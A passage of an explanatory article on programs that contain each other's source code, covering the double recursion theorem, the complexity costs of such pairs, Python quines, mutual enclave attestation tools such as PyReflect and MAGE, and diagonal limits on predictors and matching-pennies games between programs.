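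Imamura describes the general rule with a diagram in which an arrow points from each program to any program whose text it refers to. If following the arrows never leads back to the same program, copying works as long as the programmer finishes each program before the ones that refer to it. If there is a loop, copying never ends. After changing B, the programmer has to update the copy of B inside A. That changes A, so she has to update the copy of A inside B, which changes B again. The theorem replaces these endless updates with a single construction from the templates.

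The finished programs do not adjust to later edits. Suppose someone changes the last line of the letter-counting program so that it counts the letter p. The edited program still builds its partner's text correctly, because its recipe and list of jobs are intact. But the partner still builds the old version, which counts the letter c. To repair the pair, the programmer has to change the list of jobs in both programs. This changes both texts, but one round of changes is enough.

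In a larger family, an edit does not always affect every program. Suppose there are four programs, where A and B refer to each other, B also refers to D, C refers to A, and D refers to none of the others. A programmer can finish D first, then build A and B together with D's text copied in as a fixed value, and finally write C with a copy of A.

| Program edited | Programs whose text changes |
|---|---|
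| C | C |
| A | A, B and C |
| B | A, B and C |
| D | all four |

Imamura proves that building a family in stages like this gives a solution for the whole family. The theorem is needed only within a group, such as A and B, in which every program refers to every other, directly or through others. A program outside the group can change without affecting the group unless a program in the group refers to it, directly or indirectly, as A refers to D through B.

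## How much does it cost to carry the other program's source code?

The double recursion theorem turns two templates into two programs, a\* and b\*. Let p and q be the texts of the templates. The finished programs contain almost no information beyond what p and q already contain:

K(a\*) ≤ K(p, q) + c and K(b\*) ≤ K(p, q) + c.

To see why, take the shortest program that outputs the pair (p, q). Add instructions that carry out the construction from the theorem's proof on this pair and print a\*. The resulting program outputs a\*, so K(a\*) is at most the length of this program. The added instructions are the same for every p and q, and c is their length. Milovanov lists the general rule among the basic properties of complexity: if f is a computable function that always gives an answer, K(f(x)) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant that depends on f but not on x.

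A constant in this sense stays the same whatever templates the programmer picks, but it can be large. It may be longer than the rest of the code in two ten-line programs, though it hardly matters for long texts. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made the same point about the constant that comes from the choice of language. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that he thought the complexity of *War and Peace* was, for practical purposes, a definite number.

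The "constant overhead" is added to K(p, q), which covers everything in both templates, not to the program's own complexity.

### Where the complexity argument goes wrong

The complexity argument required both K(A) ≥ K(B) + K(r) and K(B) ≥ K(A) + K(s), where r and s are the two programs' own rules. These inequalities cannot both hold.

Suppose that A and B each print the other's text when they receive the input 1, and do their own jobs on any other input. The double recursion theorem supplies such a pair for any two jobs. Anyone who has A's text can get B's by running A on the input 1, and the instructions for doing this are short and always the same. The reverse holds too, so

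K(B) ≤ K(A) + c and K(A) ≤ K(B) + c.

The two complexities can therefore differ by at most c. That is a real restriction on A and B, but not a contradiction.

The mistake in the original argument was to add K(r). A does hold both B's text and the rule r, so K(A) is at least K(B, r), give or take a constant. But K(B, r) is not K(B) + K(r). The correct sum uses conditional complexity, written K(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. As Bauwens and Marchenko (2025), in *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive*, state the rule,

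K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x),

up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of K(x, y). With B for x and r for y, the amount to add is K(r|B). Since r is part of A's text, and B can print A's text, a program that is given B only has to run it and cut r out of the result. This takes a constant number of bits, plus a few to say where r begins and ends. The rule may be a million bits long and still add almost nothing to what B already contains.

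Anything the programmer adds to A also becomes part of B, because B contains A's source code. A longer rule therefore makes both programs more complex by about the same amount.

We can check von Neumann's impression that complication is "degenerative" in the same way. A program that takes no input and outputs another program can produce one that is simpler than itself, equally complex, or more complex by at most a constant, so the output need not be simpler. Small gains can accumulate. In the endless sequence of Python programs that each print the next, program number n differs from the others only in the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. The millionth program may therefore be about 20 bits more complex than the first. Complexity in this sequence grows very slowly but has no upper limit.

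### A simple program with a complex partner

Most of the length added by the construction goes to the simpler program. Suppose p is 1,000 bits long and q is 1,000,000 bits long. Suppose also that neither can be compressed and that they are independent, meaning that having one doesn't help to describe the other. Then K(p) is about 1,000 and K(q|p) is about 1,000,000, so K(p, q) is about 1,001,000. The logarithmic term is a small multiple of 20 bits.

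Both a\* and b\* then have a complexity of about 1,001,000 bits. The figure cannot be much lower, because anyone can extract both templates from either program's text. This is 0.1% more than the complexity of b\*'s own template, and about a thousand times that of a\*'s.

A cleverer construction would not help if the jobs themselves need this much information. Suppose A's job is to print a record of 1,000 coin flips, and B's is to print a record of 1,000,000. Running A gives the short record, and getting B's text from A and running it gives the long one. A's text yields both records, so its complexity is at least about 1,001,000 bits however the programmer wrote it.

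Related templates are much cheaper, since the pair counts shared information only once:

| Templates | Complexity of each template | Complexity of each finished program |
|---|---|---|
| independent, of unequal length | 1,000 and 1,000,000 bits | about 1,001,000 bits |
| independent, of equal length | 1,000,000 bits | about 2,000,000 bits |
| identical except for a few symbols | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

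In larger families, the combined length of the files grows quickly. Imamura shows that in his construction each file's length is proportional to the total length of all the templates, so the combined length is proportional to that total times the number of programs. For example, ten templates of 1,000 characters total 10,000 characters, so ten programs that each contain all ten templates total at least 100,000. The information in the family does not grow as fast, because any one file is enough to produce the other nine.

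### Writing the code once instead of twice

Complexity ignores repetition, but a file on a disk does not. In an ordinary quine most of the code appears twice, once as instructions that Python runs and once as quoted data. The following quine also does some other job, with `JOB` standing for the code that does it:

```
s='s=%r;JOB;print(s%%s)';JOB;print(s%s)
```

If the job is m characters long, the program is 33 + 2m characters long, so a job of 1,000 characters makes a program of 2,033. This assumes that the job contains no quotation marks, percent signs or other characters that Python writes differently inside a string.

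The doubling depends partly on how one stores the program. Jones points out that in a language that represents programs as trees, the running copy and the quoted copy can share one place in memory, with two pointers to it. The repetition appears only when somebody prints the program, and the printed version may be considerably larger.

A program can also avoid the repetition in print by running its own data. Python's `exec` instruction takes a string and runs it as code, which allows this quine:

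```
exec(s:='print("exec(s:=%r)"%s)')
```

The `:=` names the string `s` and also passes it to `exec`. When the string runs, it puts `s` in quotation marks, wraps `exec(s:=` and `)` around it, and prints the result, which is the original 33 characters. Only the wrapper appears twice in the program, and the rest of the code appears once, in the string. Adding a job of m characters and a semicolon at the start of the string makes the program 34 + m characters long, so a job of 1,000 characters makes a program of 1,034.

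The same method works for two programs. Here is a shorter version of the pair in which one program reports the length of its partner and the other counts the letter c in its partner:

```
n=0;exec(s:='t="n=%d;exec(s:=%r)"%(1-n,s);print(len(t) if n==0 else t.count("c"))')
```

The partner begins with `n=1` and is otherwise identical. Each program builds the other's complete text in `t`, and the marker `n` determines what the program does. The program with `n=0` prints 83, the length of each text, and the one with `n=1` prints 4.

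The earlier version of this pair had a list of both jobs and, at the end, a second copy of one of them. For jobs of m and n characters its programs had 110 + 2m + n and 110 + m + 2n characters. The shorter version has 65 + m + n in both programs. For long jobs the difference is large:

| | Program with the 1,000-character job | Program with the 1,000,000-character job |
|---|---|---|
| Own job written twice | 1,002,110 characters | 2,001,110 characters |
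| Each job written once | 1,001,065 characters | 1,001,065 characters |

The second row is the complexity bound in a form one can count: the two jobs together, plus a constant. Somebody who prefers to see the constant c itself can look at the code that builds the pair. Given two jobs as strings `p` and `q`, this line prints the program that begins with `n=0`:

```
s='t="n=%%d;exec(s:=%%r)"%%(1-n,s);print(%s if n==0 else %s)'%(p,q);print('n=0;exec(s:=%r)'%s)
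```

It has 94 characters, or 752 bits at 8 bits per character, whatever `p` and `q` are. Changing the last 0 to a 1 gives the line that prints the partner.

A program built by Kleene's construction also takes time to rebuild the text, even if its job never uses that text. Jones reports that Guillaume Bonfante, a computer scientist in Nancy, removed this waste by adding a step to the specialiser that deletes code whose results the program never uses.

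### Programs written separately

Two programs written separately are very unlikely to hold each other's text, and a count of the possible texts shows how unlikely.

For a fixed program A, fewer than 2^(c+1) texts B satisfy K(B|A) ≤ c, meaning that at most c further bits of instructions are enough to produce B from A. Each such B is the output of a program of at most c bits that takes A as input. There are 2^(c+1) − 1 such programs, and each outputs at most one text on that input.

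There are 2^1000 texts of exactly 1,000 bits, and with c = 100, fewer than 2^101 of them satisfy K(B|A) ≤ 100. Their share is below 2^101 / 2^1000 = 2^(−899), which is less than one in 10^270. A limit of 100 bits is only about twelve characters, which leaves little room for instructions, but with c = 500, half the length of the text, the share is still less than one in 10^150.

Even these figures are generous, because K(B|A) ≤ c means only that a short program could produce B from A's text, not that A itself can print B. For example, if B is a chess program and A is the same program with one line changed, K(B|A) is small, but neither program prints the other.

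The count treats every text as equally likely, but programmers don't write random strings. Two programs by different people may contain the same library, and A needs no extra text to reproduce whatever it shares with B. A would still have to supply everything specific to B, such as its author's variable names, comments and mistakes.

### Receiving the text as input

If a program receives its partner's text as input, its own text hardly has to grow. It needs its own job and a few instructions for reading the input. Here is the comparison for the independent templates of 1,000 and 1,000,000 bits, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms:

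| | Text of A | Input to A | Text of B | Input to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each program carries its partner | 1,001,000 bits | none | 1,001,000 bits | none |
| Each program receives its partner | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

A has access to about 1,001,000 bits whether it contains B's source code or receives it as input. If A receives it as input, A can stay small and nobody has to change A when B changes, but somebody has to store B's source code and deliver the right version.

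How much working memory A needs then depends on what it does with the text. In the machines that Bauwens and Marchenko use to define complexity with limited memory, the program and each input are on separate tapes, which the machine can read in one direction only and cannot write on. Only its separate working memory counts towards the limit. On such a machine, counting how often a letter occurs in a text of a million symbols takes a 20-bit counter, because the machine does not have to store the symbols it has read. To run the text as a program, the machine first has to copy it into memory, because programs jump back to earlier instructions and the tape cannot move backwards. For B's text, the copy takes about a million bits.

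A program that carries its partner's text also needs this memory if it rebuilds the whole text before using it. Receiving the text as input therefore makes the program shorter but doesn't save memory when the job needs the entire text at once.

### Source code and running state

An old puzzle imagines a map that lies somewhere in the country it depicts and shows everything there, including itself. The map must then contain a smaller map, which must contain another, and so on. This regress doesn't stop a program from containing its own source code. But a running program also has a state, which consists of the contents of its memory and its position in the code, and this state changes at every step.

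Suppose a machine has 10 bits and uses 4 of them to record the state of the whole machine. The machine has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, but the 4 bits have only 16 possible settings. If each setting stands for one state of the machine, the record can be correct in at most 16 of the 1,024 states. No encoding can make the record correct in every state, for this or any other machine, because a part with fewer bits than the whole has fewer settings than the whole has states.

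No machine can keep a correct record of its own state in every state it might be in, but a machine can hold one in some states. If the rest of its memory is all zeros, for example, a short note to that effect is enough, and an engineer could design a machine to reach such a state on purpose.

If a program takes no input, its state after t steps depends only on its source code, its starting state and t. It can have its own source code by Kleene's theorem, so if its starting state is all zeros, it only needs t to have a complete description of its state at step t. But to write that state out, it would have to run a copy of itself, and the copy needs as much memory as the original had used by step t. By the time the copy finishes, the original has run further steps, so the result describes a past state. A program that takes input also needs a record of everything it has received. Copying the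 whole memory to an external disk works, but then the record doesn't describe the disk.

The argument about length from the beginning does work when two programs must each be able to record the other's memory state. Suppose A has M bits of memory and B has N. If A can record every possible state of B and still have at least one bit left for other uses, then M ≥ N + 1. If B can do the same for A, then N ≥ M + 1, which contradicts the first inequality. Compression doesn't help, because B has 2^N possible states and A needs a different record for each. Source code avoids this problem because each program has to contain only one particular text, and the programmer can choose both texts together.

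## Has anyone built programs that hold each other's source code?

Stajano built his Python and Tcl programs, which generate each other, for a conference talk. Imamura has since built programs of this kind for a practical purpose. His August 2026 preprint uses the double recursion theorem to let two programs on different computers each check which code the other is running. He is its only author and works at a company. His programs are proofs of concept.

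### How a computer proves which code it runs

When a company rents a computer in somebody else's data centre, the owner could read the company's data or run a different program from the one they agreed on. Some processors therefore offer enclaves, isolated areas of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Attestation is how an enclave proves to an outsider which code it runs.

The proof uses a hash, a short string computed from a text of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 256 bits. Changing one character of the text produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the enclave's initial code and data. It later signs a report containing this hash, using a key that depends on a secret in the processor. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with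 the reference value, which is the hash it expects.

*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) divides the check into three questions: whether the other party is an enclave, what its hash is, and whether an enclave with that hash deserves trust. The hardware establishes the first two, but the verifier needs the reference hash in advance to decide the third.

If the verifier is itself an enclave, the obvious place for the reference value is its own code, because whoever controls the machine could supply a false value from outside. Mutual attestation requires this of both enclaves. *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation*, a post on the blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of two enclaves that must check each other before they sign data jointly.

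### The regress of hashes

Suppose a programmer builds A and B, then writes B's hash into A. This changes A's hash. She writes A's new hash into B, which changes B's hash, so the value in A is now wrong. Correcting it changes A again, and the updates never end. *Mutual Attestation*, part of the documentation for Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform made up of several enclaves, describes the same problem: "it is impossible to decide which enclave is to be built first".

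The length argument doesn't explain this regress. A SHA-256 hash takes only 32 bytes, so each program has plenty of room for the other's. A consistent pair of hashes may even exist. Write H for the hash function, and a[h] and b[h] for the two programs with the hash h written into them. The programmer needs a value h for A's hash such that

h = H(a[H(b[h])]).

If H behaves like a random function, each of the 2^256 possible values of h satisfies this equation with probability 1/2^256. On average there is one solution, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. But nobody knows a better way to find a solution than trying the values one by one, and there are more than 10^77 of them.

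The usual remedy is to keep the hashes out of the programs. Apache Teaclave relies on outside auditors, who inspect the code and sign the hashes of the enclaves they approve. Each enclave contains the auditors' public keys instead of the hashes, and loads the signed hashes when it runs. AWS proposes a notary service that stores a hash once enough authorised people have approved it. Both approaches avoid the regress, but the auditors or the notary could approve a malicious program.

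### Rebuilding the text and hashing it

Imamura's programs don't store each other's hashes either. Each program can rebuild the other's source code, and it hashes the result whenever it needs the reference value. No stored hash can go out of date. A line of Python is enough to show the idea:

```
n=0;exec(s:='import hashlib;t="n=%d;exec(s:=%r)"%(1-n,s);print(hashlib.sha256(t.encode()).hexdigest())')
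```

As in the earlier pairs, the partner begins with `n=1`. Each program prints the SHA-256 hash of the other's text, which matches the hash of the other's file if that file has no line break at the end.

Imamura's tool PyReflect produces Python programs that do this for longer jobs and larger families. Its input is a list of templates, each with a name such as `__NODE1`. Wherever a template needs the source code of a program in the family, the programmer writes that program's name. PyReflect then writes one file for each template, with five parts in this order:

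| Part | Content | Same in every file? |
|---|---|---|
| Header | a few fixed lines | yes |
| Marker | the name of this program | no |
| Data block | all the templates, the header and the framework, as encoded text | yes |
| Framework | the code that rebuilds files | yes |
| Job | this program's own template, as runnable code | no |

The framework contains a function that takes a file's name and returns its complete text. PyReflect replaces every name in the templates with a call to this function. To rebuild B, the function decodes the data block, extracts the header, the framework and B's template, and joins the five parts, with B's name as the marker. The data block does not contain itself, so the function copies the encoded text it already has, as the Python quine copies `s`. The encoding, Base64, uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, which avoids trouble with quotation marks.

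Imamura demonstrated PyReflect with two Python scripts, A and B, each with its own trusted platform module (TPM), normally a chip that stores hashes and signs reports about them. A checks B as follows:

1. A rebuilds B's source code, hashes it, and works out what value B's TPM should hold.
2. A and B exchange random numbers and temporary public keys, from which they compute a shared secret.
3. B hashes its own file and passes the hash to its TPM, which signs a report that covers this hash, A's random number and the keys.
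4. A accepts B if the signature is valid, the random number and keys are the right ones, and the reported value matches the one from step 1.

B checks A in the same way, and the two then exchange encrypted messages. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report, and the keys tie the report to this conversation.

The demonstration would not stop an impostor. By default, each script uses a software imitation of a TPM, and A accepts B's signing key without checking where it came from. Step 3 is a bigger weakness, because a dishonest script could pass on the hash of B's file instead of its own. Imamura acknowledges this and says that in a real deployment a trusted part of the system, such as a component of Linux, should do the hashing. He did show that each script can work out the correct reference value from its own code.

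### Rebuilding a compiled program

Computers often run a compiled image instead of the source code, and the hardware then hashes the image. To find B's reference value, A has to build a bit-for-bit identical image from B's source code. Ordinary build tools often fail at this because they may, for example, record the current time in the image or use a newer version of a library.

Imamura's second tool, NixReflect, therefore works with Nix, a language for describing how to build software. He pinned every component of the build to a specific hash, so the same description always produces the same image. Each program reconstructs its partner's description, builds the partner's image from it, and computes that image's reference values.

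He tested this on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of enclaves. NixReflect turned a template of 0.9 KB for two programs into two files of 3.4 KB each. The programs had no other job than to work out each other's reference values. For comparison, Imamura also made a version that only hashed the partner's source code. He ran one enclave at a time, with two virtual processors and 2 GB of memory, and averaged the times over ten runs for each program:

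| | Hashing the source code | Rebuilding the image |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving the reference value, program 1 | 0.069 seconds | 6.853 seconds |
| Deriving the reference value, program 2 | 0.064 seconds | 6.839 seconds |
| From launch to result, program 1 | 1.554 seconds | 8.415 seconds |
| From launch to result, program 2 | 1.429 seconds | 8.524 seconds |
| Size of each image | about 42 MB | 50 MB |

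Rebuilding took about a hundred times as long as hashing. The exact ratio is unreliable because Imamura timed the runs by messages on the enclave's console, which can't accurately measure times below 0.1 seconds. Programs that do real work would probably take longer to rebuild and need more memory. The partner's source code took up only a few kilobytes of the 50 MB image.

The enclaves computed reference values that matched those recorded when Imamura built the images. However, the enclaves did not then exchange signed reports, so he has not shown a complete mutual attestation on this hardware.

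He suggests that a separate enclave could build B's image in advance and issue a signed proof that a particular hash belongs to particular source code. A would still rebuild B's source code, but only to check that the proof refers to it. This would save A the seven seconds and the build tools, but A would have to trust the hardware that ran the build, which may come from a different manufacturer.

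### Recognising a program without holding its code

Two programs can recognise each other without holding each other's source code, as they do in MAGE, a system that Chen and Zhang designed for Intel's enclaves. Chen and Zhang published the final version at a security conference in 2022.

MAGE relies on the fact that SHA-256 processes a text in blocks, from beginning to end, and produces a 256-bit intermediate result after each one. Anyone who has the intermediate result, the number of bits processed so far and the rest of the text can finish the calculation without seeing the first part.

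In MAGE, each enclave consists of its own code followed by a final segment that is identical in every enclave. The segment lists the intermediate hash result for each enclave's own code. To compute B's hash, A takes B's intermediate result from the list and continues the calculation over its own copy of the segment. This avoids the regress because the intermediate results depend only on the code before the segment, so the developers can compute them all before filling the segment in.

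This takes much less computation than rebuilding an image. Each enclave on the list takes 48 bytes, so a segment of 4 KB has room for 85. Chen and Zhang found that deriving one hash with a segment of that size took 21.7 microseconds on a laptop. A group of 10,000 enclaves would need a segment of 472 KB.

PyReflect and MAGE each put one shared block into every program, but MAGE's block contains intermediate hashes, from which nobody can recover the code. A developer can join a group without giving the other developers' enclaves a copy of secret code. The drawback is that nobody can learn what B does from A's file, so anyone who wants to know has to get B's code elsewhere. With PyReflect, an auditor who has one file can rebuild the whole family and confirm that its members check one another. MAGE also depends on the order in which the hardware hashes an enclave, and Chen and Zhang had to modify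 Intel's loading software to put the shared block last. Imamura's method works with any hash function because it starts from the complete text.

*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) models MAGE's method and gives a computer-checked proof about two enclaves, A and B. A signs the number 42, B signs 43, and each can rely on the other's number after checking the other's identity. Because A's guarantee depends on B's and B's depends on A's, the proof uses Löb induction, a rule that lets a proof assume its conclusion for later steps of a program while establishing it for the current step. The model covers only enclaves on the same machine and makes simplifying assumptions about the hash function.

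Another way to avoid the regress is to run the same program on every computer and assign each copy a role at the start. Each copy can then read its own hash in its attestation report and check that its partner's report contains the same hash. Chen and Zhang mention an earlier protocol of this kind for cloning a system between two machines with identical software.

Imamura points out two drawbacks. Every computer needs the code and libraries for all the roles, including those it never plays. And if the hashed text doesn't include the role, the report has to include it separately, and the verifier has to know that the reported role is correct and that the program keeps to it.

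### When one program changes

With attestation, a program that checks for the old hash will reject an edited version, so programmers who edit one program have to replace it and every program whose text changes with it on all the computers involved. PyReflect and NixReflect currently regenerate the whole family after any change. Imamura's method of building a family in stages would often avoid regenerating some of the files, but the tools don't use it yet.

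MAGE has the same limitation, and Chen and Zhang say it's deliberate. A new version may behave differently, so the other developers should inspect it before their enclaves trust it. This caution makes sense when the developers don't trust one another, but the inspection also delays urgent security fixes. The notary that AWS proposes can approve a new hash without anyone rebuilding the other programs, but then everyone has to trust the notary.

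### Having the text and knowing that it runs

Suppose A has B's complete source code and receives a message from a computer that is supposedly running B. A can't confirm this by requesting the computer's source code and comparing it with the copy A already has, because an impostor can store B's source code and send it on request. Requesting a hash of the code doesn't help either, because the impostor can compute that too.

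A therefore needs evidence from the hardware. If the hardware hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key the impostor cannot use, the impostor cannot pass off its own code as B's. A uses its copy of B's source code only to work out which hash to expect.

This evidence is reliable only if the hardware and the program are secure. Chen and Zhang assume that Intel's enclaves are secure, although attacks such as Foreshadow had exposed the contents of enclaves before Intel issued patches. They also assume that the code inside has no memory errors that an attacker could exploit. The hash covers only the enclave's initial code and data, so if an attacker later uses such an error to take control of B, B's reports will still contain the correct hash.

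## Why does holding a program's source code not settle what it will do?

Suppose the hardware's report is genuine, so the other computer really is running B, and A holds B's complete source code. A may still be unable to work out what B will do because of Kleene's theorem, which also allows two programs to contain each other's source code.

### A program that does the opposite

Consider programs that receive another program's text as input and output 0 or 1. Suppose a predictor P takes two texts, b and x, and outputs the bit that b will output when it receives x. Suppose also that P always halts, meaning that it finishes with an answer whatever texts it receives.

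To find a program that P gets wrong, take the template

f(e, x) = 1 − P(e, x),

where e is the blank for the program's own text. Because P always halts, f is computable, and Kleene's theorem supplies a program b such that

run(b, x) = f(b, x) = 1 − P(b, x) for every x.

When b receives x, it rebuilds its own text, runs P on that text and x, and outputs the opposite of P's answer. Program b always halts because P does, so P's prediction about b is wrong for every opponent x. The same argument works for any P that always halts, so no such predictor is correct about every program.

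In the lecture notes *The Recursion Theorem*, Finlayson (2025) uses this construction to prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine accepts its input. *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* calls the two programs PREDICT and SPITE.

The following Python program is a small example without an opponent:

```
exec(s:='t="exec(s:=%r)"%s;P=lambda t:len(t)%2;print(1-P(t))')
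```

Here `P` is a crude predictor that expects a program to print 0 if its text has an even number of characters and 1 if odd. The program builds its own text in `t`, applies `P` to it and prints the bit that `P` did not predict. The text has 62 characters, so `P` predicts 0 and the program prints 1. Adding a space before `print` makes the text 63 characters long, so `P` predicts 1 and the program prints 0.

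Replacing `len(t)%2` with a more sophisticated predictor also fails, as long as the predictor always finishes and contains nothing that Python writes differently inside a string. The rest of the program is always 54 characters long, so the program that defeats a predictor is only 54 characters longer than the predictor. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(b) ≤ K(P) + c, where b is the program, P is the predictor and c is a constant that doesn't depend on P.

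P cannot avoid the error by working out its prediction and then reversing it. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a paper from the mid-1960s, call this a frequent first response to a similar argument about people. It fails because P still has a final answer however many times it reverses its prediction, and b does the opposite of that final answer. A programmer can write a new predictor, P′, that is right about b, but by the theorem, there is then another program, b′, that P′ gets wrong.

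Every predictor that always halts gets some program wrong, but this doesn't mean that some program defeats every predictor. The program b always halts, so anyone with enough time can run it to find out what it does. A predictor that always answers 1 is right about the Python program above.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1. The copier wins if the bits are equal, and the evader wins if they differ. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only her own. Brand and Dowe (2016) note in *The IMP game* that a single round has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each bit with probability 1/2.

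Now let two programs play, each holding the other's text. The copier, A, should run B and output the same bit. The evader, B, should run A and output the other bit. The double recursion theorem supplies such a pair from the templates p(a, b) = run(b) and q(a, b) = 1 − run(a), leaving out the ordinary input:

run(a\*) = run(b\*) and run(b\*) = 1 − run(a\*).

If either program halted, so would the other, and the first equation would require the two bits to be equal while the second required them to differ. So neither program halts or produces a move, even though each has the other's complete source code. A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end. On a real computer, the nested copies eventually fill the memory.

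The organiser of a game between programs needs a rule for when a program never halts and so gives no move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), which concerns a different game, assumes either that the programs always halt or that a default move replaces a missing one. In matching pennies, the default can decide the winner. If neither program halts, A wins when the default is 0 for both players, because the bits match, and B wins when it is 0 for A and 1 for B.

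Another remedy is to add randomness. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that run each other but, with a small probability ε, move without doing so, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Suppose that A and B each flip a fair coin with probability ε = 0.01, and otherwise run a fresh copy of the other program and copy or reverse its bit. A chain then includes 100 programs on average. But the copy of B that A runs makes its own random choices, which may differ from those of the B that A is playing against. As a result, each program outputs 1 exactly half the time, independently of the other, and wins half the rounds. They would do equally well by flipping a coin at the start and ignoring each other's source code.

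### Who can calculate for longer

Suppose instead that each program limits how long it simulates the other. A runs B for at most 1,000 steps and plays 0 if B has not finished. B runs A for at most 1,000,000 steps. Even if A needs 100 steps of its own for each step of B that it simulates, it moves after about 100,000 steps, well within B's limit. B gets the result, 0, and plays 1. If we swap the limits, A wins. If the limits are equal, neither simulation finishes in time, and both programs play their defaults.

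Lewis and Richardson saw that arguments about prediction depend on such limits. They were answering the philosopher Michael Scriven, who had argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. Scriven imagined a person, the avoider, who wants above all not to be predicted. If she has the same data as the predictor and can calculate well enough, she can repeat the predictor's calculation to learn the prediction, then do something else. Scriven concluded that even a perfect predictor would fail.

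According to Lewis and Richardson, Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. If the predictor cannot finish, its failure shows only that it was too weak, and if the avoider cannot finish, she cannot find out what to avoid. But how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. Against any given avoider, some predictor can calculate enough, and against any given predictor, some avoider can. It does not follow that both can calculate enough against each other. The sentence "both can do enough" could mean either claim, and Scriven needs the second, stronger one.

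Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider who never has to stop, and gave the predictor the same freedom. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the avoider would then do the opposite of a correct prediction, which is impossible. So neither ever finishes, as with a\* and b\* in matching pennies. Lewis and Richardson never mention Turing machines, but Brand and Dowe point out that their proof rests implicitly on the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding in general whether a program will halt.

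### Playing many rounds

Brand and Dowe study a version with infinitely many rounds, in which a player doesn't see the opponent's text. Each player picks a program before the game begins and may pick it at random. Before each round, the program receives only the record of which earlier rounds matched. The score is roughly the share of rounds won in the long run.

If the programs must always halt, the game has no equilibrium. Suppose the evader picks her program from some probability distribution. Since the programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, some finite list includes her choice with probability 99%. The copier can write a program that contains this list, starts by imitating the program at the top, and moves down one place after every mistake. If the evader's program is number x on the list, the copier loses at most x rounds and then wins all the rest. So against any distribution,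 the copier can get as close to a perfect score as he likes. The evader can do the same with a list of the copier's possible programs, by reversing each predicted bit. They cannot both score nearly 100%, so for any pair of strategies, at least one of them would gain by changing.

The result is different if a program may run forever and doing so counts as playing 0. The copier can then work through a list of all programs, which a computer can produce, whereas no computer can list exactly the programs that always halt. He again loses only finitely many rounds. If the program he is imitating runs forever, so does his, and they match because both count as 0. The evader cannot reverse this strategy, because her program would have to output 1 exactly when the copier's program runs forever.

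If she writes a program that runs the copier's program and reverses the result, her program is on his list too. Once he reaches it, each program runs the other without end, both count as 0, and the copier wins every round from then on.

### How complex a predictor has to be

The copier learns from the record and doesn't need the evader's source code. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines how complex a program must be to learn this way. In the paper, a predictor is a program that always halts. It takes the first n bits of an infinite sequence and guesses the next one. It learns to predict the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The predictor has unlimited time and memory, and the paper considers only computable sequences, which some program can generate. As with strings, a sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates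 it.

Every computable sequence has a predictor about as simple as the sequence itself. The predictor counts the n bits it has received, runs the program that generates the sequence until that program has produced n + 1 bits, and outputs the last bit. This takes only a fixed amount of code beyond the generating program.

Some very simple predictors learn very complex sequences. A predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on. If the sequence starts with a million coin flips, the predictor makes about half a million mistakes and then none.

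Every predictor also fails on some sequence about as simple as itself. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program that generates the sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions for reversing bits, so the sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 101010…, which most people would learn to continue in seconds.

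This result leads to a lower bound. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It fails on a sequence of complexity at most K(p) + c, and that sequence must be more complex than n, so

K(p) ≥ n − c.

Legg also shows that n + O(log n) bits are enough, that is, n bits plus a term that grows only like the logarithm of n. The predictor has a number h built in, which is how many programs of at most n bits generate an infinite sequence. After seeing k bits, it runs all the programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. From those h programs, it picks the first in alphabetical order whose output begins with the k bits seen, and outputs that program's next bit.

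At first, some of the h programs may stop later. Once k is large enough, only programs that generate infinite sequences can produce that many bits, and the observed bits rule out every sequence but the right one. Without h, the predictor would not know when to stop waiting for programs that will never produce another bit. For n = 1,000, writing h down takes about 1,021 bits.

Predicting with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's plan for a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version in *Solomonoff induction* for predictors that assign a probability to each possible next bit. Each bit of the sequence is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2, so the predictor never settles on the right answer.

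A predictor that averages over all computable predictors, giving more weight to those that have done well so far, does learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss on each bit as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit. On a sequence of any length, the average's total loss exceeds that of any one member by at most a fixed amount, which is 10 bits for a member with a starting weight of 1/1,024. But no program can compute this average, so the predictor is not itself computable.

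Narrower classes of sequences are easier to predict. Legg mentions that fairly simple predictors can learn all primitive recursive sequences, roughly those that a program can generate using only loops whose length is fixed before they begin. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) uses primitive recursive predictors as its benchmark. A predictor that learns every primitive recursive sequence cannot itself be primitive recursive, because reversing the guesses of a primitive recursive predictor gives a primitive recursive sequence that it fails on.

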